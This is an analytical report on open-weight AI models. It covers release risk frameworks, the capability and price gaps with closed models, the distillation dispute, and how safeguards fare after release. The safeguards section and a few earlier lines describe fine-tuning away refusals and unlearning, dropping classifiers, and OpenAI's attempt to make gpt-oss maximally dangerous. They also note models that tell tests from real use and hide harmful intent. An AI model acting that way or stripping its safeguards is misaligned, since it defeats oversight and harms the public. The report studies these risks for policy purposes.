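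Evidence about biology has also changed. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two experiments in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities. Novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only web search. The trial tested knowledge, not laboratory work, and used closed models such as OpenAI's o3, so it doesn't show that an open release would lead to an attack. But it suggests that a reassuring assessment can go out of date within two years.

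Kapoor and colleagues say their method is not a complete rule for deciding on releases. It offers no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also leave out scenarios in which AI systems take over. The group of 25 includes staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which all have an interest in open models.

### When small increases add up

The main objection is that every release could pass the test while the total risk keeps growing. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, calls this the "boiling frog" scenario.

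Suppose assessors approve any model that raises the total risk by no more than 10% over what existing models allow, and each new model raises it by 5%. Every model passes, but after 15 releases the total has more than doubled:

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08

If the assessors had compared each model with the situation before the first release, they would have rejected the second model, because two successive 5% increases compound to 10.25%.

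*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that an open model that only matches a closed one today could add a lot of risk later if the provider withdraws the closed model or improves its safeguards, because the open model's published weights stay available. The paper also argues that developers should not justify an open release by comparing it with their own previous one.

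Companies don't agree on a baseline either. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some compare a new model with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model and some with competitors' models. Two rivals could each justify a release by pointing to the other's last one. European transport regulation has a stricter rule, GAMAB (after its French initials), under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Taken literally, this would prevent small increases in risk from building up.

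OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its August 2025 release show how much a model's apparent contribution depends on the baseline. On questions about practical biology, the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, and other leading open models did about as well, Zhang reports. OpenAI also found that versions fine-tuned for misuse did not reach its threshold for high capability, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). On those comparisons, gpt-oss added little. But the best models in the test, some of them open, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would do, and gpt-oss might add a great deal compared with a textbook.

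Defenders of the method can reply that the problem is the moving baseline, not the six steps. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with other situations, including hypothetical ones, so assessors could fix the baseline at a particular date. But then a developer would have to answer for risks it didn't create. If a rival's weights are already public, withholding a slightly better model leaves most of the danger in place. Each developer controls only what it adds to the risk, so limiting the total risk would require an agreement among developers or binding law.

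Another reply is that better defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable, as the 2025 report notes. This works only if defences keep up, which is more plausible for email filters than for vaccines.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into a procedure is the Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework, which Tse and colleagues published in 2026. It accompanies a more general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. Much of the general framework assumes that a developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use and withdraw it. Tse and colleagues keep its six stages but replace the measures that depend on such control:

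1. Risk identification: list the ways in which people could misuse the model or cause an accident with it.
2. Risk thresholds: set "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warning signs.
3. Risk analysis: test whether the model has crossed a line.
4. Risk evaluation: put the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines how the developer may release it.
5. Risk mitigation: reduce the risk with measures that work before release or still work afterwards.
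6. Risk governance: divide responsibility among the developer, the sites that host the model and the companies that adapt it.

Developers set the thresholds by considering four dimensions. The deployment environment is where people run the model and under what rules and oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from an ordinary user copying a published jailbreak to an organisation with as much money and expertise as the developer. Enabling capability is what the model can do without safeguards. Societal resilience is how well society can withstand and recover from harm. Companies that make DNA to order add to it, for example, by checking what their customers request.

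A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment" and give no formula or units. They add that the same model could be acceptable in one society and not in another, depending on how resilient each is. This standard is hard to apply to a file that people can download anywhere, because an attacker can target the least prepared country.

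Tse and colleagues set stricter thresholds for open weights because an open release reaches every kind of user at once and lacks the provider controls that can make a more capable closed model acceptable. A professional team can also remove the safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't do so themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore assess a closed model as its provider runs it, but an open one by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. They don't specify how much lower the threshold for open models should be.

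Before release, developers should filter hazardous material out of the training data and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. They should try to remove those safeguards themselves, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with existing tools and closed models. If they change the model significantly, they should repeat the affected tests.

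How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. This brings back the moving baseline, because the same hacking ability will require less scrutiny as closed models improve. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with the red lines and by asking developers to review periodically whether cumulative growth in capabilities requires a different threshold.

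The zones then lead to different decisions:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even from maliciously altered versions.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers first or offering the model as a service while it evaluates the weights.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

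After release, developers should monitor altered versions on public hosting sites, look for patterns of abuse on similar closed services, and share warnings and incident reports. Hosting sites can check who is downloading a model. If the developer later decides that a published model belongs in the red zone, it must rely on hosts, defenders and others to respond.

The framework leaves loss of control out of the risks it identifies because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. This is an argument about marginal risk, and it doesn't mean that the danger is small. The framework still addresses loss of control in part. The red lines it adopts from the general framework cover it, and Tse and colleagues warn that a reasoning model could form a harmful intention while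 giving harmless answers.

Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, develops open-weight models and employs three of the eight contributors. Any strict threshold would constrain the company, and the document presents Z.ai's delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Involving a developer also has advantages, because developers know which tests are practical and may be more willing to listen to another developer. But the framework largely lets developers decide which zone their models belong in, and Tse and colleagues accept that developers may reach different conclusions about the same model.

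### Tiers, attackers and a survey of the evidence

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would put more of the burden of proof on developers by making each model only as open as its developer can show to be safe. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as researchers apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Other people could use it in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers, and developers should not release those at all.

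Supporters of deciding model by model want common standards because companies now make inconsistent decisions. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might increase the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks, although those benchmarks don't measure these risks.

Restricted downloads can leak, as the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model did soon after the company released them in early 2023 to researchers who filled in a form. A sandbox avoids this problem, but its users lose much of what makes open weights useful. Özcan and colleagues leave AI safety institutes to work out the thresholds.

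Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, addresses the first of Kapoor and colleagues' six steps. It describes an attacker by technical sophistication, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, with several levels for each. Money, for example, ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

These details affect the result. If one laboratory tests how much a model helps a novice and another tests how much it helps a team of experts, both may report a "marginal risk", but in Zhang's words each is "measuring a delta against a different zero". Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that few described attackers precisely. Magic, an American start-up, specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, while other policies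 referred only to "terrorists" or "low-skilled" actors. DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose models anyone can download, had mostly not published such descriptions.

Bengio and colleagues survey the evidence without making specific policy recommendations. They say the benefits of openness may outweigh the risks for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. They also say developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including what the models can do after someone removes their safeguards. They describe staged release and full access for auditors as ways to find problems early.

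### The same model under each proposal

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a reasoning model that is three months behind the best closed one. Testers remove its safeguards and give it 100 hacking tasks. It completes 40, compared with 30 for the best existing open model and 10 for people using ordinary hacking tools. In biology, the tests can't rule out that it would help a novice make a dangerous virus. The decisions below are inferences from each proposal.

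| Proposal | Likely decision | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | No verdict. The model adds 10 completed tasks over existing open models and 30 over ordinary tools, while the added biological risk is unproven. | Which baseline to use, and how much benefit would justify the added risk |
| Tse and colleagues | Probably the yellow zone: vetted partners first, and public weights later if further tests show that the model has crossed no red line. | How to combine the four dimensions |
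| Özcan and colleagues | No public download yet, but access for verified researchers or through a sandbox. | Where the thresholds lie, and how much evidence of safety is enough |
| Zhang | No verdict. Testers should first specify the attackers and repeat the tests with realistic limits. | How much risk is acceptable |
| Bengio and colleagues | No verdict. The developer should test for misuse without safeguards, and could use auditors and a staged release. | How much risk society should tolerate |

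Even the hacking score depends on how many attempts the model gets. If testers let it attempt each task 100 times, it may complete 40 tasks, but an attacker who can make only five attempts at each might complete far fewer. The score also doesn't measure how many people would try to use the model for an attack or how much damage they would do. None of the proposals quantifies how much harm would be too much or how much benefit could offset it.

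The proposals differ most on the biology result. Kapoor and colleagues look for evidence that release adds risk, while Özcan and colleagues look for evidence that it is safe. An inconclusive test therefore gives no established reason to withhold the model under Kapoor's approach, but it doesn't permit publication under Özcan's.

Inconclusive safety tests may become normal. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Zhang. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Canadian research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons the same month that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it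 is safe. If Krueger is right, decisions about individual models would depend less on the model than on which side has to prove its case. Requiring proof of safety would eventually block every highly capable open model, while requiring proof of danger would let through any model whose dangers the tests had missed.

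## Does open release restore competition?

Competition is the benefit that supporters of open release claim most often. Their argument holds only if open models are close enough to the best closed ones to replace them, the arrival of open models lowers prices, and customers switch. Testers and marketplaces publish figures on all three conditions.

Open weights have clearly increased competition among companies to run and adapt existing models. Their effect on who builds new ones is harder to see.

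### How close the substitute is

To measure the capability gap, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two scores. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

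In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out at about the same time, 1,260. The 460-point lead works out as:

10¹·¹⁵ ≈ 14 times the odds

GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, a gap of six months.

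Other measures give shorter gaps. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's index and estimated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. Raschka's 3 December update put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released, because the gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

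| Measured by | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

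Much of the disagreement over how far open models lag comes from the choice of tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions nobody can download. GLM-5.2 also trails by more on a private test. It scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but 42% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private.

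In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it uses private questions or withheld answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. The best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader, compared with 3 on the previous version.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can raise a model's public benchmark score by training it in practice environments that resemble the test. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their mix of benchmarks, yet they prefer Fable for daily work. They think this is partly because Anthropic has better tools, and largely because benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

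The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. Amazon (2026) launched Ergo in December with results on software tasks that came from its own businesses and had been kept out of the training data. Ergo completed 65.4% of them and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6%. Both beat GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation, but Opus 5.5, also closed, completed 85.3%. On a set of much longer tasks, Ergo completed 20.5%, Kimi 13.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 72.6%. Tasks from Amazon's own businesses may favor Ergo over other open models, which makes its deficit against the closed models more believable.

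On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model that Amazon tested. A company with routine programming work could therefore replace a closed model with Kimi and lose little. Kimi would be a much worse substitute for a company that wants an agent to work alone on a long project or do scientific research.

All these figures compare released models, but laboratories also hold stronger ones that they haven't released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they allow for a delay of 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. If the leading closed laboratory were 114 days ahead of its own products today, Kimi's 93-day gap would become nearly seven months. Customers can't buy an unreleased model, so the extra lead hardly affects competition for their business. It matters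 more for competition to build the next model, since a laboratory can use its best system for its own research.

### What has happened to prices

DeepSeek-R1 was the first cheap open model to alarm investors. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a January 2025 estimate that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping nearly $600 billion off its market value, as investors worried that cheaper models would need fewer chips. The shares recovered within months. The fall reflected investors' expectations and is weak evidence of what customers did. According to Cloutier and colleagues, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

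Open models today often have lower list prices than closed ones, but not always. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column assumes 90% of the tokens are input, a mix the investor Tunguz (2026) uses for comparisons.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 8.00 | 40.00 | 11.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | closed | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.80 |
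| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | open | 1.74 | 3.48 | 1.91 |
| Amazon's Ergo | open | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (May 2026) | closed | 0.75 | 4.50 | 1.13 |

Ergo costs about a tenth as much per token as Astra, but OpenAI's small model costs less than either open model. In July, Tunguz found that the median open model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek's cheapest model, V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. The OpenAI flagship prices come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the May prices from CAISI, and Ergo's price on Amazon's cloud from the software directory TrustList's *Ergo* (2026).

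Prices per token can mislead, because some models use far more tokens than others to finish the same job. Britain's AISI compared what pairs of models cost to run on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

DeepSeek's figure is so low partly because it charges only about a cent and a half per million tokens, in CAISI's May list, for text the model has already processed. An agent keeps resending its model the growing record of its work, so most of its tokens fall into that category. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, and it warns that real computing costs may differ.

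The saving is smaller against a cheap closed model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price that it could find. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost across all seven ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

By November, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on Artificial Analysis's cost frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task. No Chinese open-weight model was on it. In the October edition of the index, OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol came within 4 points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost. A business that cares only about value for money on these tests could therefore choose a closed model, although these results predate Ergo.

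OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra and cut the charge for repeated input by 60%. Supporters of open release could count these cuts as a benefit if competition from open models caused them. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google as well as with Moonshot, which releases open models, and no published evidence separates the effects of these rivals.

There is better evidence on what customers pay, from the cloud company Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes developers' requests to many different models. In Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), the fall in July came entirely from customers choosing cheaper models. Had they kept June's mix, the average price would have stayed about the same. It fell another 23.2% in August, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Together the two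 falls took a third off the average price:

(1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.232) ≈ 0.66

Anthropic did not have to join the price competition. Its tokens cost 3.4 times the average of everyone else's in June and 4.4 times in July. The ratio rose partly because Fable 5 returned from suspension and quickly grew to 13.2% of all spending on Vercel's gateway. Vercel concludes that price competition is happening in "the part of the market with the least money in it".

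### Whether customers switch

In 2025 most customers stayed with closed models, even when open models looked like better value. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue. They cost about six times as much as open models but had an advantage of only about 10% on important benchmarks.

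Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers were overspending on closed models. They looked for cases in which a customer used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks, and simulated moving that customer to the open model. The savings came to about 70% of spending, or $24.8 billion for 2025 in a market estimated at $35.1 billion. This is their headline figure, and other estimates of the market's size gave totals from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Simulated moves from open models to closed ones produced gains of only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

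The size of the unused saving depends on whether a higher benchmark score means a better model for the customer. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't observe everything a buyer cares about, such as trust, the cost of switching, or unease about foreign models. If Opus is more reliable on a company's own work than its scores suggest, some of the $24.8 billion isn't a saving. The gap between public and private test scores makes this likely.

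OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. In MIT Sloan's account of the study, Nagle says OpenRouter's users are more willing than most to try open models, so the preference for closed ones was probably even stronger elsewhere. The study left out chatbot subscriptions and models that companies run privately.

On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June and 36% in July. It reached 56% in August, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), and had passed 70% by October, according to heise online (2026). On OpenRouter, Tunguz counted 69.1% in an early-summer snapshot. *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's report, reports that the seven busiest models on OpenRouter all had open weights.

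Agents probably explain much of the change. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows weekly traffic growing from 5.4 trillion tokens in December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. Agents sent 79% of November's tokens, up from 19% a year earlier. When programs send the requests, small differences in price per token add up to large bills. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both built for long agent tasks, were released in June and July.

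The money moved much less than the tokens. Open models took under 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway until June, 8.6% in July and 14% in August. With 56% of the tokens and 14% of the spending, the average open token in August cost about an eighth as much as the average closed one:

(14 / 56) ÷ (86 / 44) ≈ 0.13

Spending on closed models through OpenRouter rose by at least 25% in July, despite their smaller share, because total spending rose 37%. Anthropic alone received 65% of the total. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese open models grew to more than half of its traffic.

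Vercel's figures have limits. Vercel calculates spending from list prices, which big customers may not pay. It also counts only four Chinese laboratories as open-weight developers, so the open share leaves out Western open models. Its customers are developers who can change models by editing a line of code. In July, three in five of the larger teams moved at least a quarter of their traffic. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that a model on the gateway now has a half-life of six weeks. A bank with a long approval process for new suppliers may change models much less often.

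Some large companies have switched, though. Pinterest fine-tunes open models on its own data. Its chief executive, William Ready, told investors that this works better for Pinterest's purposes than closed models and costs less than 8% as much per transaction, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Nagle and Yue would not have counted this use, because they excluded fine-tuned models.

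Customers switch to open models when the work is cheap and plentiful, or when they have data that can improve an open model. For hard work, they still mostly pay a premium for closed ones. Vercel thinks that is starting to change. It argues that DeepSeek and Opus never competed for the same jobs, but that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are the first open models to do a meaningful amount of the work that closed models used to do.

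### Chips and licence terms

Open weights let new companies enter the market for hosting models, and many have. Nagle and Yue describe firms such as Together AI, Groq and Cerebras, which compete to serve the same models faster or more cheaply. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, another host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. Building such a business on Claude, a closed model, would have required Anthropic's permission.

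But these hosts need chips and data centres, which a few companies still control. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell over 60% of the world's cloud computing, and most hosts depend on Nvidia for chips. An open model may even strengthen a cloud company. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* that Amazon designed Ergo together with its own Trainium3SR hardware. Anyone can download Ergo, but a host with ordinary chips may struggle to match Amazon's speed or price.

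Licences can limit hosts too. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from firms that sell access to the model above a $20 million threshold, and Lambert lists a similar condition, set at $20 million a year, for MiniMax M3. That sounds like a lot of money, but it's very little for a large host. At Ergo's blended price of $1.20 per million tokens, $20 million buys:

$20 million / $1.20 × 1 million tokens ≈ 17 trillion tokens

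Fireworks handles that many tokens in about ten hours. Even if most tokens cost a tenth as much, Fireworks would reach $20 million in about four days. In practice the condition applies to every large host, and lets Moonshot bargain over terms with the firms most able to undercut it. Its bargaining power is limited as long as hosts can instead offer GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models under permissive licences.

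Lambert lists GLM-5.3's licence among the revenue conditions, but by his account it requires a security review, rather than a commercial agreement, for companies above $10 billion. That would affect Amazon or Microsoft but hardly any specialist hosts, so it does little to protect Z.ai's sales.

The Kimi K3 licence also requires products with more than 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3". Lambert notes that such rules have rarely stuck. Amazon also wrote its own licence for Ergo, the best American open-weight model, instead of using a standard open-source one.

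### Who pays for open models

Price competition lasts only while somebody keeps paying to train new open models, because customers quickly leave old ones. In July, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models that had not been available there six months earlier. If the leading open developers stopped releasing models, their existing weights would remain free, but within a year they would probably put little pressure on closed companies' prices.

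Investors currently pay for much of the work. Z.ai's prospectus for its Hong Kong listing showed a loss of 2.96 billion yuan in 2024, more than nine times its revenue of 312 million yuan. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. By July 2026, the stock market valued the company at $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. Shareholders are betting on future profits, which Z.ai may find hard to earn while anyone can host GLM-5.2 without paying it. Moonshot has a similar problem, which its licence for Kimi K3 seems intended to address.

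Meta can afford to give models away, but it has changed course more than once. It released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025, to widespread disappointment. That July, Zuckerberg warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service, according to Epoch AI's database. It returned to open weights in October with Muse Spark Open, this time with a revenue condition. A company that had built its products on Llama could keep its copy, but for over a year it had no leading open-weight Meta model to upgrade to.

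Nvidia has a steadier motive, since cheap models increase demand for its chips. Besides publishing its Nemotron models, it has invested in Reflection AI and in Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Neither its own models nor its investments have yet produced an open model at the frontier. In Amazon's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra completed 4.1% of software tasks and Reflection's Beam completed 26.4%.

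Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence in July 2026. Its later model, Inkling 2 Small, completed 51.3% of Amazon's tasks, more than GLM-5.3. The company sells a fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial reason to want good open models. Reflection hopes to earn money from large businesses and governments that want control over their AI.

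A smaller entrant can build a useful model, though not a leading one, for relatively little money. Arcee put the cost of its Trinity models, including salaries, at about $20 million.

Amazon now has the strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, and hardly needs it to make a profit. Amazon can earn money by serving the model on its cloud, where it also sells Claude, and it owns a stake in Anthropic. Open release has added competitors, but the best-financed of them were already among the largest technology companies.

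### Whether open weights discourage investment

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argues that open weights reduce investment in frontier models. The reasoning resembles the usual case for patents. A laboratory pays for research and training before it earns anything from a new model. If a free model of similar quality soon follows, the laboratory has to cut its price before it has recovered its costs, and investors who foresee this will invest less.

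Suppose a laboratory spends $5 billion on a model that stays useful for a year. It makes $1 billion a month until an open model catches up, and $0.2 billion a month after that. These figures are invented, but they show why the length of the gap matters:

- With an eight-month gap, it makes 8 × 1 + 4 × 0.2 = $8.8 billion.
- With a four-month gap, it makes 4 × 1 + 8 × 0.2 = $5.6 billion.
- With a three-month gap, it makes 3 × 1 + 9 × 0.2 = $4.8 billion, less than it spent.

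If Ball is right, open release could lower prices today and slow the progress that open developers depend on. Cloutier and colleagues give some reason to worry. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the model that began each. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models, while in the era of agents Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They describe the time as halving with each era, but three eras are too few to establish a trend.

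One reply is that closed laboratories don't lead one another for long either. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era. If OpenAI makes Anthropic's model out of date in two months, an open model that arrives in the fourth month takes little from Anthropic. In the example above, competition among closed companies would already have reduced the $1 billion a month. Open weights differ mainly in that they can push prices lower, because any host can sell them for little more than the cost of computing.

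The other reply is based on revenue. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion, nearly all of it added since May 2025, while open models were catching up faster than ever. They argue that this progress in open models threatens frontier laboratories less than it first appears to. Jensen Huang's view that free models attract customers who later pay for closed ones is also consistent with Vercel's July figures, which show spending growing on both open and closed models.

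This evidence shows that open weights have not yet made frontier models unprofitable to sell, but it can't show how much more investors would have spent if open weights had not been released. The largest shift of traffic to open models came only in the summer and autumn of 2026, so its effect on the next round of investment may not be visible yet. People also disagree about whether less investment would be bad, since those who think AI is advancing too fast to control might welcome it.

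### The distillation dispute

Ball's argument is stronger if open developers build their models from the output of closed models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

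Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation contributes. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who says the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one of several reasons. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since the US government wants to justify restrictions and the developers want credit for their own work.

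The amount of data involved gives a rough idea of what distillation could do. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to fine-tune R1, so 16 million is easily enough to matter in the later stages of training. But if each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, an assumption, the total would be:

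16 million × 5,000 = 80 billion tokens

That is about 0.5% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The companies still had to train strong base models themselves.

Results on individual tests also count against the idea that Chinese models are mere copies. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than every other model that Artificial Analysis tested on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work. A model that only imitated Claude would be unlikely to beat it. Kimi's developers may still have started with distillation and then improved the model with reinforcement learning. There is less to copy in areas where the original companies restrict what their models will answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at writing exploits.

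A follower can still lower prices, as generic drug makers do without inventing new drugs. But if open models depend heavily on distillation, closed companies could slow their developers down by detecting suspicious accounts or keeping their best models private for longer. Competition would then last only as long as the leaders kept selling access to models worth copying. If they stopped, customers would have little protection, because open developers would have to make the next advance on their own.

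The record so far suggests that open developers mostly follow closed ones. In Cloutier and colleagues' history, a closed laboratory began each era: OpenAI with its early GPT models and then with o1, and Anthropic with Opus 4.5. Open developers have mostly improved methods and reduced costs. DeepSeek's GRPO made reinforcement learning cheaper, and other laboratories could adopt it because DeepSeek published how it worked. They could have sold R1 with only its weights, but DeepSeek's report also helped them train competing models.

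## Can safeguards survive release?

Critics of open release assume that attackers can easily remove a model's safeguards. This is true of safeguards that the provider runs around the model, since a download doesn't include them. Other safeguards are part of the weights and are released with them. For these, the assumption holds only if undoing them takes little work.

### What stays behind and what travels

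A developer can publish an open model together with a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers for signs of misuse. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the open model can leave the classifier out.

Companies that host open models can still use classifiers as safeguards. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A classifier limits what the host's customers can do, but a customer the host turns away can find another host or rent chips to run the model.

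A model keeps its refusal training when its weights are released, but further training can undo it with little compute. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, or later train the model to lose it, which researchers call unlearning.

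| Safeguard | Where it sits | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, identity checks, account bans | The provider's service | Gone, except where a host adds its own |
| Classifiers | A separate program | Optional for whoever runs the model |
| Refusal training | The weights | Works until someone trains it away, at little cost |
| Unlearning | The weights | Usually fails within a few hundred steps of further training |
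| Filtered training data | The weights, as missing knowledge | Harder to undo, but users can supply the missing facts |

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers of open models usually measure safety by how many harmful requests the released version refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would alter the model first. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they tried to make the larger version as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

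They assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained away the model's refusals, after which it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

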